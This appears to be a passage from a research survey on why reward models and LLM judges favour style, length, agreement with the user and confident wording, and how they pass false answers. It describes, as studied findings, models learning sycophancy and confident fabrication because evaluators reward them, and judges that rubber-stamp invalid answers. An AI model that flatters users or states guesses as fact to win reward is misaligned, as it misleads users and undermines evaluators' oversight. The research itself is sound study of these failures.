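Each reward scores the true answer two points higher, which gives it a sigmoid(2), or about 0.88, probability of being preferred. The training loss is therefore the same for all three, whether there are 100 such pairs or a million. Lamparth and colleagues describe this ambiguity. The rewards differ when the bare "Canberra" is compared with the fluent "Sydney", which is three points ahead on style. The first reward scores Canberra two points higher, the second scores Sydney six points higher, and the third scores Sydney two points higher.

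Pairs of answers that match in style would distinguish the three rewards. On those pairs, annotators would be expected to choose the true answer 88% of the time under the first reward, 50% under the second and 73% under the third. More data therefore helps only if it includes comparisons in which the true answer is not also the one with the favored style.

Even varied answers are not enough if the raters all like the style. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* proves that a model can in principle recover the relevant features from several people's ratings. The proof assumes that each person's reward is a linear function of hidden features, that everyone responds to all the relevant ones, and that no irrelevant feature influences everyone. If all raters favour confident wording, a model cannot learn from their ratings that confidence is irrelevant.

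The language model that a reward model is trained from can also influence its preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data with identical settings. The reward models then scored one-word answers to questions such as what is "the greatest thing ever". The Llama version ranked words about achievement and independence higher, while the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Offsetting it seemed to require about 100,000 pairs or more, and a gap remained even with that many in a further test with Qwen models.

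More data can therefore reduce a bias that comes from the starting model, but it cannot remove a bias that the labels consistently support. Christian and colleagues show that two reward models can learn different preferences from the same comparisons. They tested value words, so their result does not show that preferences for length or markdown start in the base model.

### From biased labels to a biased reward

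Shapira and colleagues work out when a bias in annotators' choices makes the learned reward favour agreement over correction. Take a user who writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks when Parliament moved there. Some possible answers accept the premise and others correct it. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, let P be the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing one. The bias statistic is

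B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over all such pairs

where answers that the original policy is likelier to write count for more. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting answers exactly when B is positive. The reason is short. In the Bradley-Terry model, ln(P / (1 − P)) equals the agreeing answer's reward minus the correcting answer's. Averaged over all pairs, this difference is the gap between the two groups' average rewards, so the gap equals B.

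The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern in them, and annotators whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. It also treats agreement as all or nothing.

Suppose there is one correcting answer and ten equally likely agreeing answers. Annotators prefer nine of the agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, and each contributes ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The tenth is so obviously wrong that annotators choose it only 10% of the time, which contributes −2.20. B is then about +0.15, and the reward favours agreement on average. If annotators choose the tenth answer only 1% of the time, its contribution falls to −4.60 and B becomes about −0.09. The reward now favours correction on average, although annotators still prefer agreement in nine of the ten pairs. A majority preference for agreement therefore doesn't determine the direction of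 the gap.

A second theorem covers annotators who do not follow the formula exactly:

reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities for these mixed pairs, and every true and fitted probability must lie between δ and 1 − δ. In the first version of the example, δ can be 0.1, so the theorem guarantees a positive gap only if the average error is below about 1.3 percentage points. This condition is demanding, but the gap may still be positive when it isn't met.

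Shapira and colleagues also scored answers with public reward models and found that answers that agreed with the user got a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts containing a user's mistake. This confirms that such gaps exist but not that annotators caused them, because the test measured rewards and not the labels used to train the models.

Annotators might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Someone who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital could mark down a correction in good faith. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They have not tested this, but a developer could test it by having independent raters score the same answers.

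### Labels written by LLM judges

According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), the open datasets UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 use judges roughly at GPT-4's level, while HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use human raters. The mathematics above is the same for both kinds of labeller.

A judge's bias could be larger than a human rater's. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. If a judge had an 80% chance of preferring the agreeing answer in every pair, B would be ln(4), or about 1.39, compared with zero for an indifferent human rater. These figures are illustrative because many of the test prompts expressed opinions rather than factual mistakes.

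Using one judge to label a whole dataset also removes the variation among raters that could help separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. If the judge is biased toward markdown, every label comes from a rater with that bias.

There is still little direct evidence that reward models inherit judges' biases. A clean test would have people and a judge label the same pairs, then train a reward model on each set of labels, but none of these studies does this. Singhal and colleagues' synthetic dataset had the most persistent length bias, but its labels came from the writing instructions, so it provides little evidence about judges.

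### Text that a judge finds probable

Self-preference may have a different origin. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) suggest in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges favour familiar text, and therefore their own answers. The study measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns the text a high probability.

Wataoka and colleagues first compared eight judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference. When people preferred GPT-4's own answer, it agreed with them 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. The researchers then tested six open models for the effect of perplexity. Four favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, to a similar degree whether or not the model had written the answer. The researchers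 could not get perplexity values for GPT-4, so the perplexity explanation remains untested on the judge with the largest bias.

Later results suggest that familiarity is only part of the cause. *Fairness or Fluency?*, which compares answers in different languages, reports correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preference. Correlations of that size mean that perplexity accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. The judge also favoured English over Chinese when the difference in perplexity was held fixed.

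*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures self-preference in the quarter of outputs that each judge found most probable. If familiarity were the only cause, self-preference should disappear among these outputs. It nearly did on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where the ratio was 1.03 (1 means no self-preference). On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the ratio was still 1.48. It was 1.88 for coding answers that the judge recognised as its own, so recognition may matter more than familiarity. The two are hard to separate, however, because a judge may recognise its own work by its familiar wording. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines answer style and the data used in a judge's later training as other possible causes.

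### Which source has the best support?

The evidence is strongest for preference data as a source of length bias in reward models. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that it had equal numbers of long and short winners, the bias largely disappeared on two of three datasets. Balancing also shrank those datasets and lowered accuracy, so some of the change may reflect a weaker reward model. The bias remained on the third dataset, RLCD, so balancing is not always enough.

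The imbalance in the labels is usually too small to explain the whole bias, so training must magnify it. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the presence of the five features they studied had an average correlation of +0.36 with reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices on the same rewritten pairs. The training labels favoured jargon only slightly, but on the test pairs for jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. But people and reward models preferred lists at about the same rate, so for that feature the reward models may simply have learned what raters like.

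The evidence that raters trust assertive answers is also strong, but Hosking and colleagues did not test whether a reward model learns to favour them. The claim that annotators cause reward models to favour sycophancy rests more on theory, and results from human raters conflict. The causes of LLM judges' preferences are even less certain. Familiar wording explains some of their preference for their own output, but it does not explain why the judges tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues favoured flattery that people did not.

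## How does a false answer pass a judge's check?

A judge may approve a false answer because good writing raised the accuracy score, or because several true claims outweighed the false one. It may not have learned the fact in question, or it may make the same mistake as the answering model. It may also reach its verdict on other grounds and then write a plausible justification. More than one of these can contribute to a single approval.

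### Style affects the mark for accuracy

Developers often ask a judge for separate marks on accuracy, completeness and style, hoping that good writing won't hide a mistake. This works only if the judge marks each quality independently. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) examined this on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. Four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judged the answers overall and on each of five criteria. The table shows how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, averaged over the judges.

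| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The style scores ranked the models in exactly the same order as the overall scores, with a correlation of 0.999, so these judges practically treated better style and a better answer as the same thing. This does not prove that style determined the overall score, because a judge with a good general impression of a model could have raised its style score to match. Correctness also has a high correlation with the overall score, perhaps because models that write better tend to be more accurate.

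Feuer and colleagues also edited the answers of one model and measured how far its score fell, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They changed one important fact in each answer by hand, for example by turning a condition that always holds into one that never holds. This lowered the score by 13%. A sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%, heavy compression by 63% and bland wording by 8%. The score is a win rate against the baseline model, so roughly speaking, most of the answers that had been winning still won with a false statement in them.

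A judge has some reason to mark down an assistant for being sarcastic to users, but hardly seven times as much as for misinforming them. Part of the gap may be because GPT-4o mini, a small model even in 2024, lacked the knowledge to detect some of the changed facts. These judges are all old by now, and most features of style had much less effect on the newer judges in JudgeBiasBench.

Giving accuracy more weight doesn't help if style has already raised the accuracy mark. Suppose a judge uses the toy score as its accuracy mark, so that the fluent "Sydney" gets 3 and the bare "Canberra" gets 2. Doubling the weight of accuracy gives them 6 and 4, so the false answer is further ahead.

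### True claims outweigh a false one

Even a judge that detects an error can approve the answer if it averages its scores across criteria. Suppose it scores answers out of 5 on each of five criteria, and gives a false answer 1 for accuracy and 5 for the other four. The average is 4.2, which passes a threshold of 4.

The same thing can happen within the accuracy mark. In the earlier example about Canberra, three of the four claims were true, so the answer was 75% correct. If the model adds six more true claims about the city, the answer becomes 90% correct, although the false claim is still there. An average is reasonable when errors are minor and about equally serious, but it is a poor way to mark an answer about a medicine that gets nine facts right and the dose wrong.

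There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. The closest is from *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which four judges marked 224 exam answers by high-school students, using the reference solution and a marking scheme. The researchers then examined the 64 answers where Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points. In 26 of them, the two disagreed about how serious an error was, and Gemini often gave partial credit for reasoning that the student had not supplied. In another 20, Gemini was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The remaining 18 involved unusual formatting or skipped steps. Mao and colleagues conclude that the judge favours answers that are "roughly correct", which fits the idea that a judge excuses errors when other parts of the answer are good. The researchers did not test whether adding correct steps to a wrong solution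 raises its mark.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Consensus* that feedback on a student's program may diagnose a bug correctly but propose a fix that doesn't work. A judge therefore has to check both parts before calling the feedback valid.

### The judge does not know the fact

A judge can be good at comparing answers and still pass a false one because it doesn't know the subject. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) tested evaluators on answers to Korean questions. After adjusting for model size, the researchers found that a model's score on an English test of judging predicted its performance much better than its score on Korean benchmarks did, so the general ability to compare answers had carried over to Korean. But both LLM judges and reward models lacked the knowledge to catch false information or misrepresentations of Korean culture that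 people had planted in the answers, and failed to penalise them.

A false answer may also pass because the judge makes the same error as the model that wrote it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models in pairs on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

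That baseline is probably too low, since some wrong options tempt almost everyone. But a judge's reliability depends on the 60% itself. Suppose a model gives 100 false answers, and the judge would have got 50 of those questions wrong too. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 50, the judge approves 30 false answers because they match its own.

Kim and colleagues ran a simple version of this check by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. The judge inflated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, particularly those from the same company. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were incorrect. A real judge also reads the explanation for an answer, which gives it some chance to correct itself that this design leaves out.

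A more capable judge makes fewer of these errors, but other capable models are more likely to share the ones it does make. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in much newer judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer in 91% to 93% of 400 pairs from RewardBench2. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. The three judges made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

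If two judges each have an error rate of 8% and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second judge repeats the first one's error about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. A majority vote of three independent judges with 92% accuracy would be about 98% accurate. The actual majority vote was 93.3% accurate, hardly better than one judge.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, because accurate judges would all be marked wrong on a mislabeled pair. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation among their open models. But those models were wrong on more than a third of the pairs. A few bad labels would make up a much larger share of the errors of a judge that is nearly always right.

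Changing the type of judge may not prevent these errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, a cheaper kind of grader. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at a high effort setting. Shared training could explain this, but so could an overly literal reading of the marking scheme or disagreement among the human raters. The data cannot separate these causes.

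### Fluent reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives the judge more to check, but it can also make a false answer more persuasive. When Qwen3-8B was asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is, it placed the song on the wrong album and then reasoned coherently to the wrong name, Amanda Kessel. The correct answer is Lisa Stelly.

The example comes from *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026). Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got only 23.2% right. Ten judges then assessed whether each answer was correct, seeing either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning. The paper gives errors as shares of all answers. For six of the judges, the table converts these into the percentage of false answers and the percentage of correct answers that each judge accepted.

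| Judge | False, answer only | False, with reasoning | Correct, answer only | Correct, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 84 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 58 | 74 | 94 | 94 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19 | 57 | 75 | 85 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 89 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 91 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 91 | 56 |

Qwen's reasoning badly misled the weaker judges. GLM-4-Z1-32B had been the best of the ten at rejecting false answers, but it accepted three times as many once it saw the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the reasoning to find mistakes, but they also became more likely to reject correct answers, and Claude rejected 44% of those.

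When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, all the judges, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept false answers. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's arguments were better structured, which made their flaws harder to spot. How well a judge resists weak reasoning therefore does not reliably predict how it will handle the output of a model as capable as itself.

To find out what the judges were responding to, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, into the reasoning and left the answers unchanged. Of these answers, 44.8% were correct. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers with the original reasoning and 18.4% when the statements were added at the start. DeepSeek-V3.1's acceptance rate fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, so it rejected nearly every correct answer. Replacing the true statements with false ones usually lowered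 acceptance further, but adding more false statements did not consistently lower it more.

The judges used coherence as a sign of whether an answer was true. This is sensible for a judge that doesn't know the answer, since muddled reasoning often leads to wrong conclusions, but it fails when a model reasons coherently from a false premise. Authorship seems to matter little here, because Qwen3-8B accepted about the same share of its own answers whether it checked them straight after writing them or acted as an outside judge.

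Tu and colleagues asked the judges for a verdict without letting them work through the question first. Judges that reason before deciding might do better, so the results may overstate the problem for developers who now use judges that way.

### Explanations written after the verdict

A reader can check whether a judge's explanation discusses facts or only form, but this is a safeguard only if the explanation gives the real reasons for the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges of summaries. In most of the tests, the two summaries paraphrased the same content, so neither deserved to win. The researchers then padded one of them with redundant text, or made its tone more assertive without changing its facts.

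They compared three prompts. A direct prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. A criteria prompt told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. An evidence-first prompt made the judge write notes with quotations from the texts, score the summaries from those notes alone, and then give a verdict. The table shows how many percentage points the verdicts moved towards the altered summary and how many explanations echoed the change, for example by treating padding as detail. Each range covers the five judges.

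| Prompt | Verdict shift, padding | Matching explanations, padding | Verdict shift, assertive tone | Matching explanations, assertive tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4–11 | 30–55% | 4–11 | 48–67% |
| Criteria | 9–14 | 48–70% | 8–14 | 50–70% |
| Evidence first | 0–2 | 15–26% | 0–2 | 18–26% |

Giving the judges criteria made them easier to sway. Tapwal and colleagues think an assertive tone earned extra credit under headings such as fluency. If so, a list of criteria gives a judge more chances to reward style, the problem Feuer and colleagues found, and also lets it justify the result in respectable terms.

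Another possible cause is the order of the output. The direct prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict. The paper describes the criteria prompt as collecting notes before the verdict, but the version it prints also puts the verdict first. Only the evidence-first prompt clearly makes the judge record its evidence before giving a verdict.

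Labels affected verdicts less consistently. When the researchers told the judges, wrongly, which summary came from an LLM and which from an older extractive program, the direct verdicts barely changed. When they then revealed the correct labels, the judges changed 76% to 85% of those verdicts, although the summaries were the same. The evidence-first prompt reduced this to between 5% and 22%. Some judges may have taken the correction as a hint that their first verdict was wrong.

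These are small models, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The summaries were also equally good, so the test shows how a judge breaks a tie and then explains its choice. It does not show whether a judge that prefers a false answer to a true one explains its choice in the same way. This matters because a reader who sees an answer praised for its precision may take the praise as independent support for the answer's claims.

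### How many false answers get through?

Jain and colleagues had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and had the same 14 models judge all of it. Human experts spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from six of the models. About 7.5% of the nearly 6,000 comments were invalid. Most of the invalid comments made incorrect suggestions, and about a fifth referred to code that was not in the student's program.

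Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. AICET's own summary of the project, *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, calls this rubber-stamping. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge, caught 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. A high rank on Chatbot Arena did not predict skill at catching errors.

A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, as one would expect if the judges tended to miss the same ones. Rejecting a comment whenever four judges objected raised the figure to 30.9%.

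For example, such a judge might gate 1,000 answers, 20% of them false, with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25.

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 768 | 150 | 918 |
| Rejected | 32 | 50 | 82 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The gate passes 91.8% of the answers, and 16.3% of those are false. Without the gate, 20% would be false, so it helps very little. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures, 12.2% of the accepted answers would be false, but the gate would also reject 130 true answers instead of 32.

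Overall accuracy hides this weakness. The gate classifies 81.8% of the answers correctly, but accepting every answer would score 80%. If only 7.5% of the answers were false, as in the Singapore data, the same gate would score 90.7%, while accepting every answer would score 92.5%.

The pass rate is misleading too. If g is the share of true answers, then

pass rate = g × sensitivity + (1 − g) × (1 − specificity)

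If a new version of the model raises g from 80% to 90%, halving the share of false answers, the pass rate rises only from 91.8% to 93.9%. Developers who know the gate's sensitivity and specificity can estimate g from the pass rate, but the estimate doesn't identify which accepted answers are false.

The Singapore figures come from one task and from models released up to 2025. Judges did better on short factual questions in the test by Tu and colleagues, where GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each caught about 70% of the false answers without seeing any reasoning. Checking feedback on a program is harder because the judge has to work out what the student intended and what the code does. The Singapore results also don't show why the judges accepted so much. The judges could have been lenient in general or failed to follow the code. The fluent wording of the comments may also have swayed them, since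 Jain and colleagues did not vary the style.

### Rewriting answers in a standard style

Style does not appear to be the main cause of judges' mistakes. Mao and colleagues took 72 of the student answers that a judge had mismarked by at least two points and rewrote each one in a standard format, keeping its logic. The judge still mismarked 88.9% of them by at least two points, and its mark matched the expert's exactly in only 2.8%.

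The rewriting may have contributed little even to the small improvement. The researchers chose these answers because the judge had failed on them, so some marks would probably have moved closer to the expert's on a second attempt without any rewriting.

The judges were given the correct solution, so the lack of a reference cannot explain the failures either. The marking scheme is not the cause, because a second person who re-marked 50 of the answers never differed from the original expert by two points or more. Gemini 3 Pro differed from the expert by that much on 28.7% of all the answers, and the rate rose to 34.8% when it was told to verify the solution before marking.

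The same judge's score was off by two points or more on only 12.8% of solutions that language models had written to the same problems. Mao and colleagues suggest that students make mistakes in ways that are hard for models to follow. They report that the steps in students' errors were much less predictable to a small language model than those in models' errors, and that rewriting the steps did not make them more predictable.

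This is good evidence that judges fail for reasons other than style, but it applies only indirectly to hallucination. The students' answers were often untidy, so the rewriting removed bad style that might have counted against them. Hallucinated answers, by contrast, are usually well written. A more direct test would be to take polished false answers that a judge has approved, rewrite them plainly, and count how many the judge still accepts.

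## Why do evaluators mark down expressed uncertainty?

A model that doesn't know an answer can state a guess as fact, give the guess with a warning, or admit that it doesn't know. An evaluator that marks down uncertainty rewards the model for stating the guess as fact on the questions it is most likely to get wrong. An evaluator that favours length encourages false statements only indirectly, because a longer answer has more room for mistakes.

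Some evaluators have learned to give confident wording higher scores. Others have no such bias, but they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats both as incentives for confident fabrication. They need different remedies, though, because an evaluator with no bias toward confident wording can still reward guessing.

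### Hedged answers and reward models

Fein and colleagues set out how a sound reward model should rank four answers to a question it is able to judge. For the capital of Australia, the order from best to worst would be:

1. "The answer is Canberra."
2. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra."
3. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Sydney."
4. "The answer is Sydney."

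This order rewards a policy for hedging only when it is unsure. Suppose a direct right answer scores 3 points, a hedged right answer 2, a hedged wrong answer 1 and a direct wrong answer 0. If the policy's answer has probability p of being right, stating it directly scores 3p on average and hedging scores 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Hedging therefore scores higher only when p is below 50%. If the direct version of every answer, right or wrong, scored higher than the hedged version, the policy would maximize its score by never hedging, however low p was.

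The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested come close to that second pattern. The researchers used the wording above on four sets of questions from GSM8K (maths problems), MMLU, PlausibleQA and BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks). The first two columns of numbers show how often each reward model preferred the hedged answer, averaged over the four sets. The last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when the correct answer was hedged.

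| Reward model | Hedged false over direct false | Hedged correct over direct false | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |

All five evaluators preferred the direct false answer overall, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. Three of them did worse than chance at choosing between a hedged true answer and a direct false one. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, probably because it was already low.

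A preference for directness would be reasonable if it appeared only on questions where the reward model could identify the correct answer. Fein and colleagues tested this by comparing direct and hedged versions of the correct answer, separating questions the model had ranked correctly from those it had got wrong. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the direct version every time in both groups, so its preference did not depend on whether it could identify the correct answer.

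AllenAI-Llama-8B did much better on PlausibleQA. It chose the direct version 85% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and only 24% of the time when it had not. It also preferred hedged false answers to direct ones in 63% of comparisons. A reward model can evidently respond sensibly to hedging on some material, although this one chose the direct version more than 99% of the time in maths.

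The test used a single hedging phrase in front of a very short answer, so the hedge made up much of the text. In an answer of several paragraphs, one cautious sentence might lower the score less.

### Stated confidence

Models can also express uncertainty as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers from RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs, along with a prompt explaining the scale of 0 to 10. They drew the numbers at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low, so the numbers were unrelated to the quality of the answers.

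When the researchers compared two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with high stated confidence, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected that answer. When the better answer had a low confidence number and the worse one had a high number, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they had without any numbers.

The source of this preference is unclear. Leng and colleagues note that preference data rarely contains explicit confidence scores, so the reward models probably did not learn to reward a confidence score of 9 directly. They may have generalised from a preference for assured prose, which would fit Hosking and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers reported more errors in answers that sounded unsure. Hedged answers may also have been worse on average in the training data, since people and models tend to hedge where their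 knowledge is weaker. Hedging would then be a useful cue that the reward models rely on too heavily.

Newer reward models use stated confidence a little better. Fein and colleagues had reward models choose between low, medium and high stated confidence, then correlated each model's preferred level with whether it had ranked the answers correctly. The correlation was highest for Skywork-Llama-8B, at 0.35, and zero for DeBERTa. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still lists confidence among the attributes that can raise an answer's reward when the answer is less correct.

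Leng and colleagues also compared policy models before and after training on a reward signal. The trained models gave themselves mostly high confidence scores, while the earlier versions used more of the scale. In the researchers' own experiments, ordinary reward training generally raised accuracy but worsened calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers.

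They proposed two corrections. One trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on the answers raters chose and low confidence on those they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence line, the average is a running average of recent rewards, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. If the average is 2, an answer with a reward of 3 gets an adjusted reward of 4 when the model states full confidence and 2 when it states zero confidence. An answer with a reward of 1 gets 0 with full confidence and 2 with zero confidence. Stating high confidence therefore raises the model's reward only when its answer scores above the running average.

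Both corrections improved calibration in Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B without a general loss of accuracy. On grade-school maths, the first correction reduced Llama's average calibration error by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary reward training, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. But neither correction depends on whether the answer is true. They tie confidence to the reward or to the raters' choice, so a fluent false answer that scores above average still gets a higher reward when the model says it is certain.

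### Hedged answers and LLM judges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges in two ways. In the first test, GPT-4o added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers to factual questions, and people checked that the edits were natural and left the facts unchanged. The judges then marked each answer against a reference. In the second test, the judges chose between a correct and a false answer to an instruction, without a reference. The table gives the results, in per cent, for correct answers written by GPT-4 and for the paired comparisons.

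| Judge | Correct answer accepted, plain | Correct answer accepted, hedged | Right choice, both plain | Right choice, correct answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 |

GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of the hedged correct answers, although it was given the reference. It also accepted only 11.4% of false answers when they were hedged, compared with 17.9% when they were not, so hedging counted against an answer whether or not it was right. GPT-4-turbo was an exception in the first test, but even it made more mistakes in the paired comparisons.

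Emphatic wording, such as "I am confident that", did not help. Most of the judges accepted slightly fewer correct answers with it than without it. The judges therefore penalized doubt more than they rewarded emphatic confidence.

Some of the hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", read almost like refusals, and a strict judge might treat them as no answer. Human markers did not, and they matched the reference labels about as often on hedged answers (87.0%) as on plain ones (87.3%). Hosking's crowdworkers may have judged answers by tone because they had no answer key, whereas markers with a reference can check the answers directly.

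The same bias can reorder a leaderboard. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers hedged the stronger model's answers, it won only 22.8%. Part of that drop is fair, because an assistant that hedges everything it says is less useful, but the facts in its answers had not changed.

These judges date from 2024 or earlier. JudgeBiasBench made the worse answer sound more confident instead of hedging the better one, and the correct verdicts of strong judges from 2025 usually didn't change. Tone probably affected these judges less than the older ones, though it still had some effect.

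### When guessing is the best strategy

Even an evaluator with no learned preference for confidence can mark down uncertainty because of its scoring rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations persist because most benchmarks are scored like exams with no penalty for wrong answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining whenever p is above zero. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

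Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first says "I don't know" 40 times and scores 60 with no false answers. The second guesses, and on average it scores 70 and gives 30 false answers. A developer who chooses the model with the higher score will therefore choose the one that hallucinates.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an LLM judge to score answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a "fair" answer containing a hallucination. Grading that accepts only exact answers also discourages vague but true ones. If someone was born on 12 October, a grader looking for the exact date gives "sometime in autumn" zero, the same score as the false answer "30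 September".

This argument explains why hallucinations survive later training. Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of hallucinations to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has barely seen. Under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after that first stage, even if the text contains no errors.

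### Putting a price on errors

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 makes a mistake cost 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it cost 9.

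With t = 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure of its answer would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence it would earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 by answering, so it should answer. In the earlier example, this penalty leaves the cautious model's score at 60 and lowers the guessing model's from 70 to −20.

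Penalising wrong answers is an old idea in exams and hallucination research. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty, and that the main benchmarks should use the rule, not just a few specialised ones. No single way of answering is best for every penalty, but a model that is told the penalty can guess freely in a quiz and abstain more often when the penalty is high.

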